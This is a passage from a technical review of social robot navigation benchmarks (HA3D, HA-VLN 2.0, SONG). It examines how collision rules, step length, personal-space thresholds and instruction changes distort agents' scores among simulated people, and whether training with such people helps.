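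SONG, the simulator whose human figures are made of small coloured blobs, uses a collision rule much closer to physical contact. It records a collision with a person when the centres of more than five blobs lie inside the robot's body, which has a radius of 0.2 m. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the exact point of contact varies because blobs are denser on some figures and clothes than on others. To succeed in SONG, the robot must stay within the limits on contact with people and obstacles and come within 1 m of the goal in at most 200 steps. SR in SONG therefore measures something largely different from SR in HA-VLN 2.0.

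### How step size changes the score

Even with a fixed rule, a collision score depends on how often the simulator checks for collisions. Dong and colleagues tested this by varying the length of BEVBert's forward step in unseen buildings. In most tests, the simulator checked for collisions only at the end of each step. For the two longest step lengths, they repeated the test with a check every 0.25 m along the way.

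| Forward step | Collision check | TCR | CR | SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | end of step | 12.60 | 54% | 22% |
| 0.25 m (default) | end of step | 4.71 | 55% | 21% |
| 0.40 m | end of step | 2.63 | 44% | 25% |
| 1.00 m | end of step | 0.63 | 26% | 26% |
| 1.00 m | every 0.25 m | 26.97 | 94% | 0.4% |
| 2.25 m | end of step | 0.10 | 10% | 3% |
| 2.25 m | every 0.25 m | 112.78 | 97% | 0% |

BEVBert gets its best success rate, and less than half its usual CR, with 1 m steps and checks only at the end. With checks every 0.25 m, its success rate falls from 0.26 to 0.004, or from about 480 of the 1,839 episodes to about seven.

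The geometry explains part of this. If a collision means overlapping bodies, a person occupies at most 0.8 m of the agent's path. A 1 m step can start in front of a person and end behind them, passing through them without triggering a collision check. With 0.25 m steps, a path through the middle of the person would trigger at least three checks.

The effect also fits the overlap rule for collisions better than the 1 m rule in the appendix. Under the 1 m rule, an agent passing half a metre from someone would travel 1.73 m inside the circle around that person, so even a 1 m step would have to end inside it at least once. CR should then have changed little between steps of 0.25 m and 1 m, but it fell from 55% to 26%. However, BEVBert may also have taken different routes with longer steps, which could have affected CR.

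Finer checking can't account for the whole drop, because the default agent is also checked every 0.25 m and its SR is 21%. The repeated test changed how the agent could move as well as how often the simulator checked for collisions. HA-VLN 2.0 returns an agent to its previous position after a collision, so an agent that can move only in whole metres may fail repeatedly at a gap that it could get through with shorter steps. The average of 27 collisions per episode suggests that the agent was repeatedly hitting the same obstacle. The 26% depends partly on moves that no physical robot could make, but the 0.4% isn't a corrected estimate of how well BEVBert avoids people.

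In the top rows, cutting the step from the default 0.25 m to 0.10 m multiplied TCR by 2.7 but left CR and SR almost unchanged. Multiplying TCR by step length gives similar distances, 1.26 m for the shorter step and 1.18 m for the default. TCR evidently measures how much of the route the agent spends in collision, counted in steps, rather than how many people it bumps into. Agents with different step lengths therefore can't be compared on TCR.

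The simulator always checks discrete agents for collisions at the end of a jump, and their jumps are often longer than a metre. Dong's group warns about such "teleport-like" movement. A discrete agent's low TCR partly reflects how rarely the simulator checks for collisions.

### Distance and time

Other scores measure how close the robot comes to people without calling it a collision. If d_t is the distance to the nearest person at time step t, and the run has T steps, then

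minimum distance = the smallest d_t in the run

personal-space compliance = (number of steps with d_t ≥ D) / T

where D is the chosen threshold. SONG uses 0.5 m. Other papers use 0.45 m or 0.25 m, and the choice matters. Suppose a robot passes somebody, and ten evenly spaced measurements give distances of 2.0, 1.4, 0.9, 0.6, 0.48, 0.40, 0.30, 0.48, 0.8 and 1.5 m. With D at 0.25 m the robot's compliance is 100%, at 0.45 m it is 80%, and at 0.5 m it is 60%. With HA3D's 1 m it would be 30%. The minimum distance is 0.30 m throughout.

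The meaning of a 0.5 m distance also depends on whether it is measured between centres or between surfaces. A person with a radius of 0.30 m and a robot with a radius of 0.20 m touch when their centres are 0.5 m apart, whereas 0.5 m between their surfaces is a comfortable gap for a small robot to leave.

Thresholds near half a metre go back to the anthropologist Edward Hall, who divided the space around a person into four zones in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966). The intimate zone reaches to about 0.45 m, the personal zone to 1.2 m and the social zone to 3.6 m, with the public zone beyond. A robot that stays 0.6 m from everybody has full personal-space compliance in SONG even though it is driving through Hall's personal zone the whole time, because the score's threshold is closer to the limit of his intimate zone.

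Hall based his distances mainly on middle-class adults from the north-eastern United States, and he was describing the space people keep from one another. The same distances may not apply to a knee-high machine on wheels. The space people want from it probably depends on its speed and on whether they can see it coming.

Distance alone leaves out speed. Time to collision adds it by asking when the two bodies would touch if both kept their present velocities. With p for the position of the person relative to the robot, v for their relative velocity, and R for the sum of their radii, it is the smallest t ≥ 0 for which

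|p + v·t| = R

The time to collision is infinite if no such t exists. For a head-on approach, it is the gap divided by the closing speed, as in the earlier corridor example.

The distance rule and time to collision can give opposite results. A robot parked 0.4 m from somebody reading at a desk breaks the 0.5 m rule at every step, but its time to collision is infinite. A robot 1.2 m from a person, with the gap closing at 1.5 m/s, obeys the rule but would collide in 0.8 seconds. The robot in the earlier stopping example needed 0.7 seconds to stop, so it would have 0.1 seconds to spare. Neither HA-VLN 2.0 nor SONG reports time to collision, although a simulator that knows every position and velocity could compute it easily.

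### Personal space on runs that end early

SONG's hard episodes show how runs of very different lengths can affect a distance score. Huang's group compared the five human operators with two navigation policies, NoMaD, which was trained on real-world driving, and NavDP, which was trained in simulation.

| Hard episodes | NoMaD | NavDP | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 3% | 3% | 80% |
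| Runs ending against walls or furniture | 96% | 63% | 1.5% |
| Runs ending in a collision with a person | 0% | 34% | 18.5% |
| Personal-space compliance | 94.4% | 96.3% | 85.2% |
| Minimum distance, average | 1.13 m | 0.46 m | 0.52 m |

NoMaD almost never reaches its goal, but it scores better than the human operators on personal-space compliance, minimum distance, collisions with people, and smoothness. SONG measures smoothness by how quickly the path's curvature changes (0.10 for NoMaD and 7.37 for the operators, where lower is better). Someone who saw only these scores would choose NoMaD.

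The operators had lower compliance than NoMaD largely because they drove most of the route and had to pass everybody on it, while 96% of NoMaD's runs ended against walls or furniture. A robot that gets stuck behind a cabinet near the start never reaches the crossing where the people are.

NavDP did meet people. It hit someone in about a third of the hard episodes but still had the highest compliance in the table. In SONG, hitting a person ends the run, so only the few steps just before contact count as violations. If a robot and a person close the last half metre at 1.5 m/s, those steps last a third of a second, which leaves compliance at 98% in a 20-second run. A robot that passes close to the same person without hitting them may spend longer inside the threshold and score lower.

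A better comparison would report collisions per encounter. SONG already counts how many people would come within 3 m of a robot driving the planned route, and uses the count to grade difficulty. Encounters could be measured by counting the people who actually came within 3 m during each run. Readers could then see whether NoMaD had enough encounters to draw any conclusion from its lack of collisions.

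Another option is to compare policies only over the part of the route that all of them completed. This removes the advantage of crashing early but discards most of the data when one policy is very weak.

### Averages over successful runs

Averaging a score over successful runs only causes a related distortion. If success requires that the robot hit nobody, as in SONG, the average excludes every run that ended in a collision with a person. Suppose a robot's closest approach to anyone is 0.9 m in each of four successful runs, and it hits somebody in the other six. Its average minimum distance is 0.9 m over the successful runs but 0.36 m over all ten, counting contact as zero.

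Huang and colleagues average completion time over successful runs only. On the easy episodes, NoMaD succeeded 21.5% of the time and the human operators 95.5%. NoMaD's successful runs took 30.0 seconds on average and the operators' took 34.8, so the policy appears to be faster than a person even though it failed far more often.

Another score from the same table shows that NoMaD's successes came on shorter routes. Success weighted by time (STL) works like SPL, but with times in place of path lengths. NoMaD's STL is 9.2% and the operators' is 83.8%. Dividing STL by the success rate gives the average ratio of ideal to actual time among successful runs, which is 0.43 for NoMaD and 0.88 for the operators. Even when NoMaD succeeded, it was much slower than the operators for the length of the route. Its average time was lower because the average excluded most of the longer routes.

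The same effect produces an odd trend for NavDP, whose average time rises from 79 seconds on the easy episodes to 121 on the medium ones, then falls to 56, based on three runs, on the hard ones. A fourth policy, SocialNav, has no average time on the hard episodes because it never succeeded on them.

The ratios are safer to use than the times in seconds, which don't fit the stated step limit. Huang's group gives a limit of 200 steps at ten steps per second, so every run should end within 20 seconds, but all of these averages are longer. Perhaps one step of the policy covers several steps of the simulator.

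SPL and STL avoid the selection problem by scoring failures as zero. Distance scores have no natural value for failures. Zero would be reasonable if the robot hit a person, but not if it got stuck alone in a bathroom. The simplest remedy is to report distance scores over all runs, along with how far the robot got and the share of runs with each outcome.

### Principles for judging a robot among people

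Distances and collisions cover only part of what people expect of a robot in a hallway. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2025) defines a socially navigating robot more broadly, by eight principles, and gives guidelines for metrics, test scenarios, benchmarks, datasets and simulators. It also proposes a common framework for metrics to make results from different simulators and robots easier to compare.

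The table compares the eight principles with the scores of HA-VLN 2.0 and SONG, which leave out much of what the principles cover. The examples in the middle column are illustrative.

| Principle | What it might mean at a doorway | Closest score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The robot doesn't hit anyone coming through | collision rates |
| Comfort | It doesn't crowd the person who is holding the door | personal-space compliance, minimum distance |
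| Legibility | People can tell whether it will go first or wait | path smoothness, loosely |
| Politeness | It lets somebody with a heavy box go first | none |
| Social competency | It keeps to the side that people in the building use | none |
| Agent understanding | It recognises that someone is about to come out | none directly |
| Proactivity | It backs up when it and a person block each other | none |
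| Responsiveness to context | It behaves differently outside an operating theatre | none |

Some of these gaps are hard to close in current simulators. A robot can't show that it can resolve a standoff if the simulated person follows a fixed path regardless of what the robot does. It also can't show politeness unless that person can benefit from it.

Other gaps would be easier to close. Many HA-VLN 2.0 instructions contain social requests, such as keeping to the right side of the hallway, not disturbing a couple in conversation, or not blocking the photographer when stopping. TCR, CR and SR measure compliance with these requests only through distance. An agent that stops in front of the photographer's camera is not penalized if it is far enough away. A simulator that records the photographer's position and the direction they are facing could test the request directly.

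The choice of test scenarios matters as much as the scoring formula. An average over hundreds of random routes can hide a robot's poor handling of blind corners if it handles open rooms well. Fixed situations, such as a head-on meeting in a corridor, a crossing at a right angle, or a person coming out of a door, reveal such failures, and developers can repeat them after each change. SONG partly does this by sampling routes that run with, against, or close to a pedestrian, but its main results are averages over all of these routes.

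### Asking the people involved

Comfort, legibility and politeness are partly about what a person thinks as a robot passes, so the most direct evidence is that person's own account. Researchers can ask afterward whether the robot came too close, whether its next move was clear, and whether the person would want it in their building. Standard questionnaires cover part of this. The Robotic Social Attributes Scale covers warmth, competence and discomfort, and the Godspeed questionnaire includes perceived safety.

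Answers like these can settle questions that a log of positions can't. Two robots might both pass 0.6 m from a person, one after slowing down well ahead and moving to the side, the other after coming up fast from behind. Both would score 100% on personal-space compliance with a 0.5 m threshold, but few people would rate them equally.

Self-report also has faults. Volunteers in a laboratory know that the robot is being tested and that somebody will stop it if necessary. They may like the robot because it is new, though it would annoy them after a few weeks, or give kind answers because its builder is standing next to them. People who volunteer are also less likely to be afraid of robots than people who just work in the building. It helps to hide which policy is running from participants and to have them meet the policies in random order.

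Questionnaire studies also need many participants. Consider ratings from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a study designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each participant meets only one policy, the study needs about 140 people per policy. If everyone meets both, and the two ratings have a correlation of 0.5 across participants, about 70 people in total are enough. A simulator can run thousands of episodes with less effort, so questionnaires can't replace automatic scores during development.

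Researchers can check human-aware scores against ratings from people who have encountered the robot. By recording the robot's movements alongside these ratings, they can test whether discomfort rises below 0.5 m, below 1 m, or mainly when the time to collision gets short. The threshold would then come from people who had met that robot, rather than from a convention about how far apart Americans stood in the 1960s. Simulated people can't provide such ratings. Showing volunteers video of the simulation is only a partial substitute, because the robot can't hit them.

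## What happens when people are added to the test

Zero-shot tests put agents trained in empty scans among simulated people, so they measure the drop from S₀ to S₁. Success rates fall steeply in the zero-shot results for HA3D, HA-VLN 2.0 and SONG. It is harder to say how much of the fall comes from people, because HA3D's results appeared under the wrong headings, and the instructions and the definition of success also changed in both instruction-following benchmarks when people were added.

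### Swapped columns in the HA3D results

Li and colleagues tested four agents on HA3D's discrete routes. Their published table gives Airbert a success rate of 62% in empty buildings it trained in and 75% in empty new ones. That looks wrong, because agents normally do better in familiar buildings. The other three agents show the same reversal. The weakest of them, Speaker-Follower, appears to succeed 35% of the time in familiar buildings and 66% in new ones.

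Two other tables show that the headings of the two columns without people are swapped. In its comparison of static and dynamic surroundings, Li's group lists the 75% for seen buildings and the 62% for unseen ones. Dong and colleagues later listed the same four agents in unseen buildings without people, and their success rates and navigation errors match Li's "seen" column exactly. The columns with people look correct, since further tables in Li's paper give the same split for the retrained agents.

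Putting the headings right gives these zero-shot success rates.

| Agent | Seen, no people | Seen, people | Unseen, no people | Unseen, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbert | 75% | 30% | 62% | 25% |
| Recurrent VLN-BERT (PREVALENT) | 72% | 26% | 63% | 21% |
| Recurrent VLN-BERT (OSCAR) | 71% | 23% | 59% | 20% |
| Speaker-Follower | 66% | 24% | 35% | 40% |

The names in brackets are the two pretrained models from which Recurrent VLN-BERT started.

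Speaker-Follower's row still makes no sense, because it shows the agent gaining five points in unseen buildings when people are added and stopping closer to its goals, at 4.96 m instead of 6.62 m. Its two results with people may also be swapped. If so, it would fall from 66% to 40% in seen buildings and from 35% to 24% in unseen ones, which is plausible, but no other table confirms the swap. The row is best left out of any comparison.

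With the right headings, Airbert loses 60% of its successes in both seen and unseen buildings. The printed headings put the losses at 52% in seen buildings and 67% in unseen ones, which makes people seem to do more harm when the building is unfamiliar. The other two usable agents also lose about two thirds in both splits. Airbert's corrected navigation error in unseen buildings rises by 79%, from 4.01 m to 7.16 m, rather than by the "over 167%" that Li's group reports. The swapped headings also affect the group's comparison after retraining.

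### Agents that end up in the wrong place

HA3D's strict success rate counts both missed goals and collisions as failures, so even the corrected drop from 62% to 25% doesn't show that Airbert kept bumping into people.

Navigation error, the distance from the goal at which an agent stops, is useful here because it doesn't depend on a collision rule. Airbert's average error rose by more than 3 m when people were present, to 7.16 m. Speaker-Follower, tested in empty unseen buildings, has an average error of 6.62 m and succeeds 35% of the time. An agent with Airbert's error would probably succeed in around 30% of episodes even if collisions weren't counted. This rough estimate suggests that most of Airbert's lost successes are episodes in which it went to the wrong place.

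People blocking the way can't be the main reason the agents fail, because Li's expert planner, which has the map and routes around occupied viewpoints, still succeeds in 89% of episodes in the unseen buildings. The agents also kept their panoramic view in these tests, so the failures don't come from losing it.

The instructions are a more likely cause. HA3D's instructions average 69 words and use about 4,500 distinct words, compared with 29 and 990 in R2R. Much of the added text gives no directions. Li's group found that about 72% of the activities in the instructions take place in the surroundings, while 18% are obstacles on the route. An agent trained on short directions has to work out that a woman folding laundry across the room is neither a landmark to walk to nor a place to turn.

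### BEVBert and other agents in the continuous setting

Dong's group ran a similar test in HA-VLN 2.0, where agents move in small steps. The clearest case is BEVBert, which builds a map as it goes. In unseen buildings, it succeeds in 58% of episodes on the empty benchmark and 15% with people. With 1,839 episodes, sampling error is at most about two points either way, so chance can't explain the drop.

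The table lists BEVBert and three other agents, all trained only in empty scans. ETPNav plans over a graph of the places it has seen. Dong designed the other two, HA-VLN-CMA and HA-VLN-VL.

| Zero-shot, unseen buildings | Success rate | Navigation error | Collisions per episode | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVBert | 15% | 6.10 m | 5.72 | 56% |
| HA-VLN-CMA | 9% | 6.62 m | 32.48 | 70% |
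| ETPNav | 8% | 7.40 m | 7.94 | 71% |
| HA-VLN-VL | 6% | 7.15 m | 3.97 | 46% |

HA-VLN-VL has the fewest collisions but also the lowest success rate, so a low collision rate is not evidence that an agent can find its way among people. HA-VLN-CMA's 32 collisions per episode are the number of time steps it spent in collision, not the number of people it hit.

Testing in familiar buildings helps only a little. BEVBert reaches 19% in buildings it has seen before, and 14% on a separate test set of 3,408 instructions in 18 withheld buildings.

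Dong's group also tested NaVid and NaVILA, which build on large pretrained vision-language models, but only zero-shot. The group argues that retraining them on the benchmark's instructions alone would discard much of what they had learned from larger datasets. Such models have probably seen many images of people, so they might cope better than agents that learned mainly from scans. Comparing them with the agents in the table can't settle this, because both models had only a forward-facing colour camera, while the other four received panoramas with depth. A fairer test would compare each model's performance with and without people.

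All these agents perform well below the best agents of 2026. An agent that scores above 75% on empty routes may follow long instructions much better than BEVBert, and its score could drop less when people are added.

### People, longer instructions and a stricter rule

BEVBert's success rate fell from 58% to 15% when the test changed in three ways: the buildings now contained people, language models rewrote the instructions to mention the people, and an episode with an excess collision no longer counted as a success.

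An example from the prompt Dong's group used to rewrite instructions shows how much an instruction can change. The original is 26 words long and directs the agent into a hall, past a landing and to the first door on the right. The rewritten version is about 80 words long and adds somebody on a quiet phone call, a request to keep quiet, and a cleaner with a vacuum. It also puts the destination at the end of the hallway, which the original did not. If the first door on the right isn't at the end, the new directions contradict each other.

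The stricter rule is the easiest of the three to put a limit on. An agent that reached the goal but failed because of a collision must have collided, so the rule can't have cost more successes than there were episodes with collisions. With β for the share of routes that people affect, and assuming that the software treats an unused collision allowance as zero:

ordinary success rate ≤ SR + β · CR

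People's movements cross 35.5% of HA-VLN 2.0's routes. Using that figure for β gives a limit of 0.15 + 0.355 × 0.56, or about 35%. The rule would then explain at most 20 of the 43 points that BEVBert lost, and the other 23 would come from runs where the agent missed its goal. The limit depends heavily on β. If people affected 70% of the routes, it would be 54%, and the rule could explain nearly the whole drop.

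In a second approach, Dong's group ran a cross-domain test that mixed simulators and instruction sets. Merged cells make the published table hard to read, but each row's meaning can be worked out from the accompanying text and the rule that no two rows repeat a combination. The group tested two agents under three conditions each, in unseen buildings. Both agents had trained with people, so these are not zero-shot results, but each agent stays the same across columns.

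| Agent | No people, short instructions | People, short instructions | People, long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVBert, continuous | 54% (5.11 m) | 27% (4.35 m) | 21% (5.51 m) |
| Recurrent VLN-BERT, discrete | 55% (4.62 m) | 33% (5.21 m) | 24% (6.11 m) |

The figures in brackets are navigation errors. BEVBert had trained on the long instructions and Recurrent VLN-BERT on the short ones.

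The first step adds people and the stricter rule together. BEVBert's success rate halves, but on average the agent stops closer to its goals than it did in the empty buildings. If people had sent it the wrong way, it should have stopped farther from them. More likely, BEVBert still reached many of its goals but collided on the way, so those episodes counted as failures under the rule.

The average error could be misleading. An agent that gets stuck behind somebody 6 m from its goal has a smaller error than one that wanders 15 m off in an empty building, though both have failed. If people often stopped BEVBert from wandering, its average error could fall while it missed more goals. Adding people raised the discrete agent's error by about 0.6 m, so the rule is less likely to account for that agent's whole drop.

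The second step changes only the instructions. BEVBert drops 6 points and the discrete agent drops 9, and each agent's error rises by about a metre. The drop can be larger for an agent that has never trained on long instructions. Another version of BEVBert, trained among people but with the short instructions, fell from 29% to 15%, and its error grew from 4.13 m to 6.23 m.

That last result is the best guide to the zero-shot test, because it ends at the same 15% and almost the same error. It suggests that longer instructions account for roughly 14 of the 43 points BEVBert lost, and people together with the collision rule for roughly 29. The instructions' share may be smaller, because the version that scored 29% had trained with people, and the original BEVBert might have done worse around people even on short instructions.

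The order of the steps also matters, because a run in which the agent both goes the wrong way and hits someone counts as one failure, which is attributed to whichever change comes first. Testing long instructions in an empty building would help, although the instructions would mention people who aren't there. It would be simpler to publish the ordinary success rate alongside the strict one for the same runs, which would separate missed goals from collisions without a new experiment.

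### Cylinders in place of people

Dong's group also replaced the human figures with cylinders and reran three agents, which helps show what it is about people that causes trouble. The cylinder runs leave out the enrichment stage, which had added more people, groups and extra movement, so the fair comparison is with the runs that used people before enrichment.

| Agent | In the scene | Collisions per episode | Collision rate | Success rate |
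|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVBert | people, enriched | 5.72 | 56% | 15% |
| BEVBert | people, not enriched | 5.11 | 46% | 17% |
| BEVBert | cylinders | 3.25 | 35% | 19% |
| ETPNav | people, enriched | 7.94 | 71% | 8% |
| ETPNav | people, not enriched | 6.12 | 63% | 10% |
| ETPNav | cylinders | 4.47 | 53% | 14% |
| Recurrent VLN-BERT | people, enriched | 0.31 | 79% | 22% |
| Recurrent VLN-BERT | people, not enriched | 0.27 | 64% | 27% |
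| Recurrent VLN-BERT | cylinders | 0.19 | 42% | 26% |

Replacing people with cylinders cut collisions by 36% for BEVBert, 27% for ETPNav and 30% for the discrete agent. Success rose by 2 points for BEVBert and 4 for ETPNav, but fell by 1 for the discrete agent. The percentages in the published table are larger because they compare cylinders with enriched people, which combines the effects of two changes.

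Dong and colleagues conclude that agents don't treat people merely as generic moving obstacles. Swapping the figures changed the number of collisions, which supports that conclusion in a narrow sense. But it doesn't show that the agents recognise people as people, and several more mundane explanations would fit the same numbers.

The simplest factor is the person's shape. Somebody lying on a sofa or reaching across a table takes up more floor space than an upright cylinder, unless the cylinder is wide enough to cover the whole pose. An agent is more likely to avoid a smaller obstacle by chance. Limbs also move during an animation, so an arm may swing out and hit an agent that has stopped safely beside someone.

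Another possible reason agents hit people more often than cylinders is that the agents' image features respond weakly to shapes that were absent in training. The training scans contain columns, lamps and bins, which look more like a cylinder than like a person. An agent that has learned to steer around these objects would probably steer around a cylinder too.

A third possibility is that the instructions lead the agent towards people. In R2R, an object named in the instruction is usually something to walk towards or past. When the instruction mentions a man on the phone near the stairs, an agent trained on R2R may head for him as it would for a named armchair. A cylinder matches nothing in the text, so it doesn't attract the agent. Repeating the cylinder test with the short instructions, which don't mention the people, would check this. Using cylinders with the same outline on the floor as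 the figures they replace would check the effect of shape.

Whichever explanation is right, human form accounts for only a small part of the drop in success. With cylinders in the scene, BEVBert succeeds in 19% of episodes, far below its 58% in empty buildings. It hits the cylinders less than it hits enriched people, but its navigation error, 6.13 m, is almost the same.

### SONG with and without people

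SONG avoids the problem of longer instructions because it doesn't use instructions. Whether or not people are present, the robot gets the goal's coordinates or, in one case, a picture taken from the goal. Huang and colleagues ran four published policies without further training and, for comparison, had five human operators steer the same robot.

| Success rate | Easy | Medium | Hard | No people |
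|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoMaD | 21.5% | 11% | 3% | 39.5% |
| SocialNav | 19% | 6% | 0% | 41% |
| iPlanner | 15% | 4.5% | 3% | 23% |
| NavDP | 12.5% | 7% | 3% | 37.5% |
| Human operators | 95.5% | 85.5% | 80% | not reported |

The operators show that the episodes are feasible, even with a limited view and no map. They had one attempt at each.

The fall from easy to hard episodes isn't purely an effect of people. Huang's group graded each episode on the number of people near the route, but also on the route's length, its number of sharp turns, and the space between the robot and the nearest obstacles. A hard episode may be hard because the route is long and twisting, which would fit the many hard runs that ended with NoMaD hitting walls or furniture.

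With nobody in the scene, the policies still failed in 59% to 77% of episodes (last column), nearly always by hitting something fixed. Most of their failures in SONG therefore have nothing to do with people. Huang and colleagues similarly conclude that current policies need basic safety before social etiquette.

Measuring the effect of people requires knowing which episodes the runs without people used. The main text doesn't give their difficulty, but rates such as 39.5% and 37.5% are possible with 200 episodes and impossible with 100 or 500. The easy and medium sets have 200 episodes each, while the hard set has 100. The short completion times suggest the easy set. If that is right, adding people changed how the runs ended as follows.

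| Policy | Success | Ended against walls or furniture | Ended in a collision with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoMaD | 39.5% → 21.5% | 59% → 73.5% | 0% → 3% |
| SocialNav | 41% → 19% | 59% → 27.5% | 0% → 53.5% |
| iPlanner | 23% → 15% | 77.5% → 40% | 0% → 45% |
| NavDP | 37.5% → 12.5% | 62.5% → 39.5% | 0% → 47.5% |

Adding people lowered the policies' success rates by 8 to 25 points. For three of the policies, the drop was much smaller than the share of episodes that ended in a collision with a person, because many of those episodes would have failed anyway. iPlanner hit somebody in 45% of episodes but lost only 8 points, so in most of those episodes a wall or a cabinet would have stopped it later if the person hadn't been there. If the medium episodes were used as the baseline without people instead, the drops would be larger, between 18.5 and 35 points.

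The drop in success is a poor measure of harm in this case, because a run that ends with the agent hitting a person counts as a failure just like one that ends with it hitting a bookcase. If the agent hits a person in a run where it would otherwise have hit a bookcase, the score stays the same.

The human operators failed differently. In the hard episodes, nearly all their failures were collisions with people, because they had nearly solved the static part of the task. A policy has to handle the static part about that well before SONG can measure its behaviour around people with any precision.

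### Whether real-world data explains NoMaD's lead

NoMaD has the highest success rate in the easy and medium episodes, although Huang and colleagues describe its design as simpler than its rivals'. They attribute this to its training data. NoMaD was trained on real-world driving, NavDP only on simulation, and SocialNav on both. Without people, the three score within 3.5 points of each other, so Huang and colleagues infer that NoMaD's advantage is in handling people, whose behavior it learned from real recordings.

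NoMaD's lead is small. Over all 500 episodes with people, NoMaD succeeded 68 times, SocialNav 50 times and NavDP 42 times. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for NoMaD's lead is −0.4 to 7.6 percentage points over SocialNav and 1.3 to 9.1 percentage points over NavDP. NoMaD is probably better than NavDP, but its lead over SocialNav could be due to chance. In the hard episodes, NoMaD tied with NavDP and iPlanner.

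SocialNav's results also fit the explanation badly. If real-world data teaches a policy to avoid people, SocialNav should hit them less often than NavDP, which was trained without any such data. It hit them more often at every difficulty level: 53.5% against 47.5% in the easy episodes, 44.5% against 43% in the medium ones, and 48% against 34% in the hard ones.

The three policies also differ in design and inputs, which could matter as much as their training data. Only NoMaD gets a picture taken at the goal instead of coordinates, and it uses colour images alone, while NavDP also has depth. Ranking the policies therefore can't isolate the effect of the data. That would require training one design twice, once on real driving and once on a similar amount of simulated driving, and giving both versions the same kind of goal.

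The best evidence for Huang's explanation is that NoMaD rarely hits people. This could be because it crashes into furniture first, but that doesn't seem to fully explain it. Among the easy runs that did not end in a collision with a wall or furniture, NoMaD hit a person in about 11%, compared with 74% for SocialNav and 79% for NavDP. This comparison favours NoMaD because it mostly gets through on short routes, where it meets fewer people, but route length alone probably doesn't explain such a wide gap.

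However, NoMaD's way of avoiding people may make it hit walls and furniture more often. If the runs without people used the easy set, adding people raised the share of its runs that ended in such collisions by 14.5 points, while the same share fell for the other three policies. NoMaD may be swerving away from people into furniture, or people may be blocking its view of the parts of the room that it needs to match with its goal picture. To find out which, researchers could check recordings of the runs to see whether somebody was close to the robot just before it collided.

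## Whether training with simulated people helps

If policies fail around people because they trained in empty scans, adding simulated people to those scans should reduce the failures. The clearest evidence would be fewer collisions with people in unseen buildings when nothing else about the training has changed. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the simulated people could be too crude to learn from even if the explanation is right.

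### Retraining on the human-aware benchmarks

Li and colleagues retrained their four agents on HA3D. The table gives success rates in unseen buildings, with the swapped headings corrected. It leaves out Speaker-Follower, whose zero-shot result is unreliable.

| Agent | No people | People, zero-shot | People, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbert | 62% | 25% | 40% |
| Recurrent VLN-BERT (OSCAR) | 59% | 20% | 38% |
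| Recurrent VLN-BERT (PREVALENT) | 63% | 21% | 36% |

Retraining recovers between 36% and 46% of the lost successes. Li's group compares Airbert's 40% success rate with the 89% achieved by the group's expert planner, called the oracle. That 49-point gap overstates the effect of people, because Airbert reaches only 62% in empty buildings. People, longer instructions and the stricter success rule together account for at most 22 points of the gap.

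The retrained agents still collide often. Airbert's collision rate in unseen buildings is between 67% and 74%, depending on the table, while the oracle's is under 4%. Li's main tables list collision rates only for retrained agents, so they can't show whether retraining lowered those rates.

Dong and colleagues report both. The arrows run from zero-shot to retrained, again in unseen buildings.

| Agent | Success rate | Navigation error | Collisions per episode | Collision rate |
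|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVBert | 15% → 21% | 6.10 → 5.51 m | 5.72 → 4.71 | 56% → 55% |
| ETPNav | 8% → 17% | 7.40 → 5.43 m | 7.94 → 6.94 | 71% → 58% |
| HA-VLN-VL | 6% → 14% | 7.15 → 5.35 m | 3.97 → 6.63 | 46% → 59% |

All three agents succeed more often, and the gains are larger than chance would explain over 1,839 episodes. Only ETPNav has a clearly lower collision rate. BEVBert's hardly changes, and in the separate test buildings it rises from 54% to 58%. HA-VLN-VL more than doubles its success rate but hits people more often, perhaps because it now gets further along its routes and meets more people. A fourth agent, HA-VLN-CMA, went from 32 collisions per episode to 8. Every step spent in contact adds to the count, so this agent probably learned to stop pushing against people.

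Retraining with simulated people only slightly lowers BEVBert's success rate in empty buildings. Dong's group reports 37% for the version trained without people and 35% for the retrained one. These figures don't match the 58% and 54% quoted earlier for the same two versions, even though the retrained version's navigation error is 5.11 m in both cases. The drop is 2 percentage points in one pair and 4 in the other.

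### People or longer instructions

Retraining on HA-VLN 2.0 introduces both people in the scans and long instructions that mention them. Dong's cross-domain test separates the effects of these two changes. Every agent in the next table took the same test, which included people, long instructions and unseen buildings.

| Training | BEVBert | Recurrent VLN-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| No people, short instructions | 15% | 22% |
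| People, short instructions | 15% | 24% |
| People, long instructions | 21% | 39% |

Adding people to the training without the new instructions did not improve BEVBert and improved the discrete agent by only 2 points. Nearly all the improvement came with the new instructions. This is the most direct test of the causal claim on either benchmark, and the result goes against it. But the middle row depends on reading merged table cells correctly, and another of Dong's tables gives the discrete agent 33% instead of 39%. The long instructions may also hide a benefit of training with people, because an agent that misreads them fails whether or not it has learned to avoid people. Testing the first two versions among people with short instructions would show whether they do.

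Agents may also have learned little from the simulated people in HA-VLN 2.0, since most of those people barely travel. The expert's demonstrations could matter too, although showing Airbert detours around people did not teach it to avoid them. Li's group trained it once with the usual expert, which takes the best route, and once with their own, which plans around people. In unseen buildings, the success rate was 41% with the usual expert and 40% with theirs, and the collision rates were 69% and 67%. In seen buildings, the collision rate rose from 52% with the usual expert to 63% with theirs.

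### Penalties for hitting people

Reinforcement learning offers another route, since a reward can penalise a collision without an expert to demonstrate the alternative. Li and colleagues tried this with an agent of their own, VLN-DT, which learns from 10,000 random walks through the buildings. For every recorded step, the agent receives the sum of all rewards still to come in that walk,

Ĝ_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

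and learns to predict the action that followed. At test time, the developer sets Ĝ to a high value, and the agent picks actions that went with high totals in training. Rewarding progress alone led to roundabout routes and many collisions. Penalising movement away from the goal helped modestly, and a further penalty for hitting people brought no significant gain.

This is weak evidence against penalties in general. VLN-DT succeeds in only 11% of episodes in unseen buildings, so there was little behaviour for a penalty to refine. The single total also mixes the two aims, so a middling value can mean the agent reached the goal but hit somebody, or hit nobody but stopped short. Random walks also contain few examples of an agent steering around a person on purpose.

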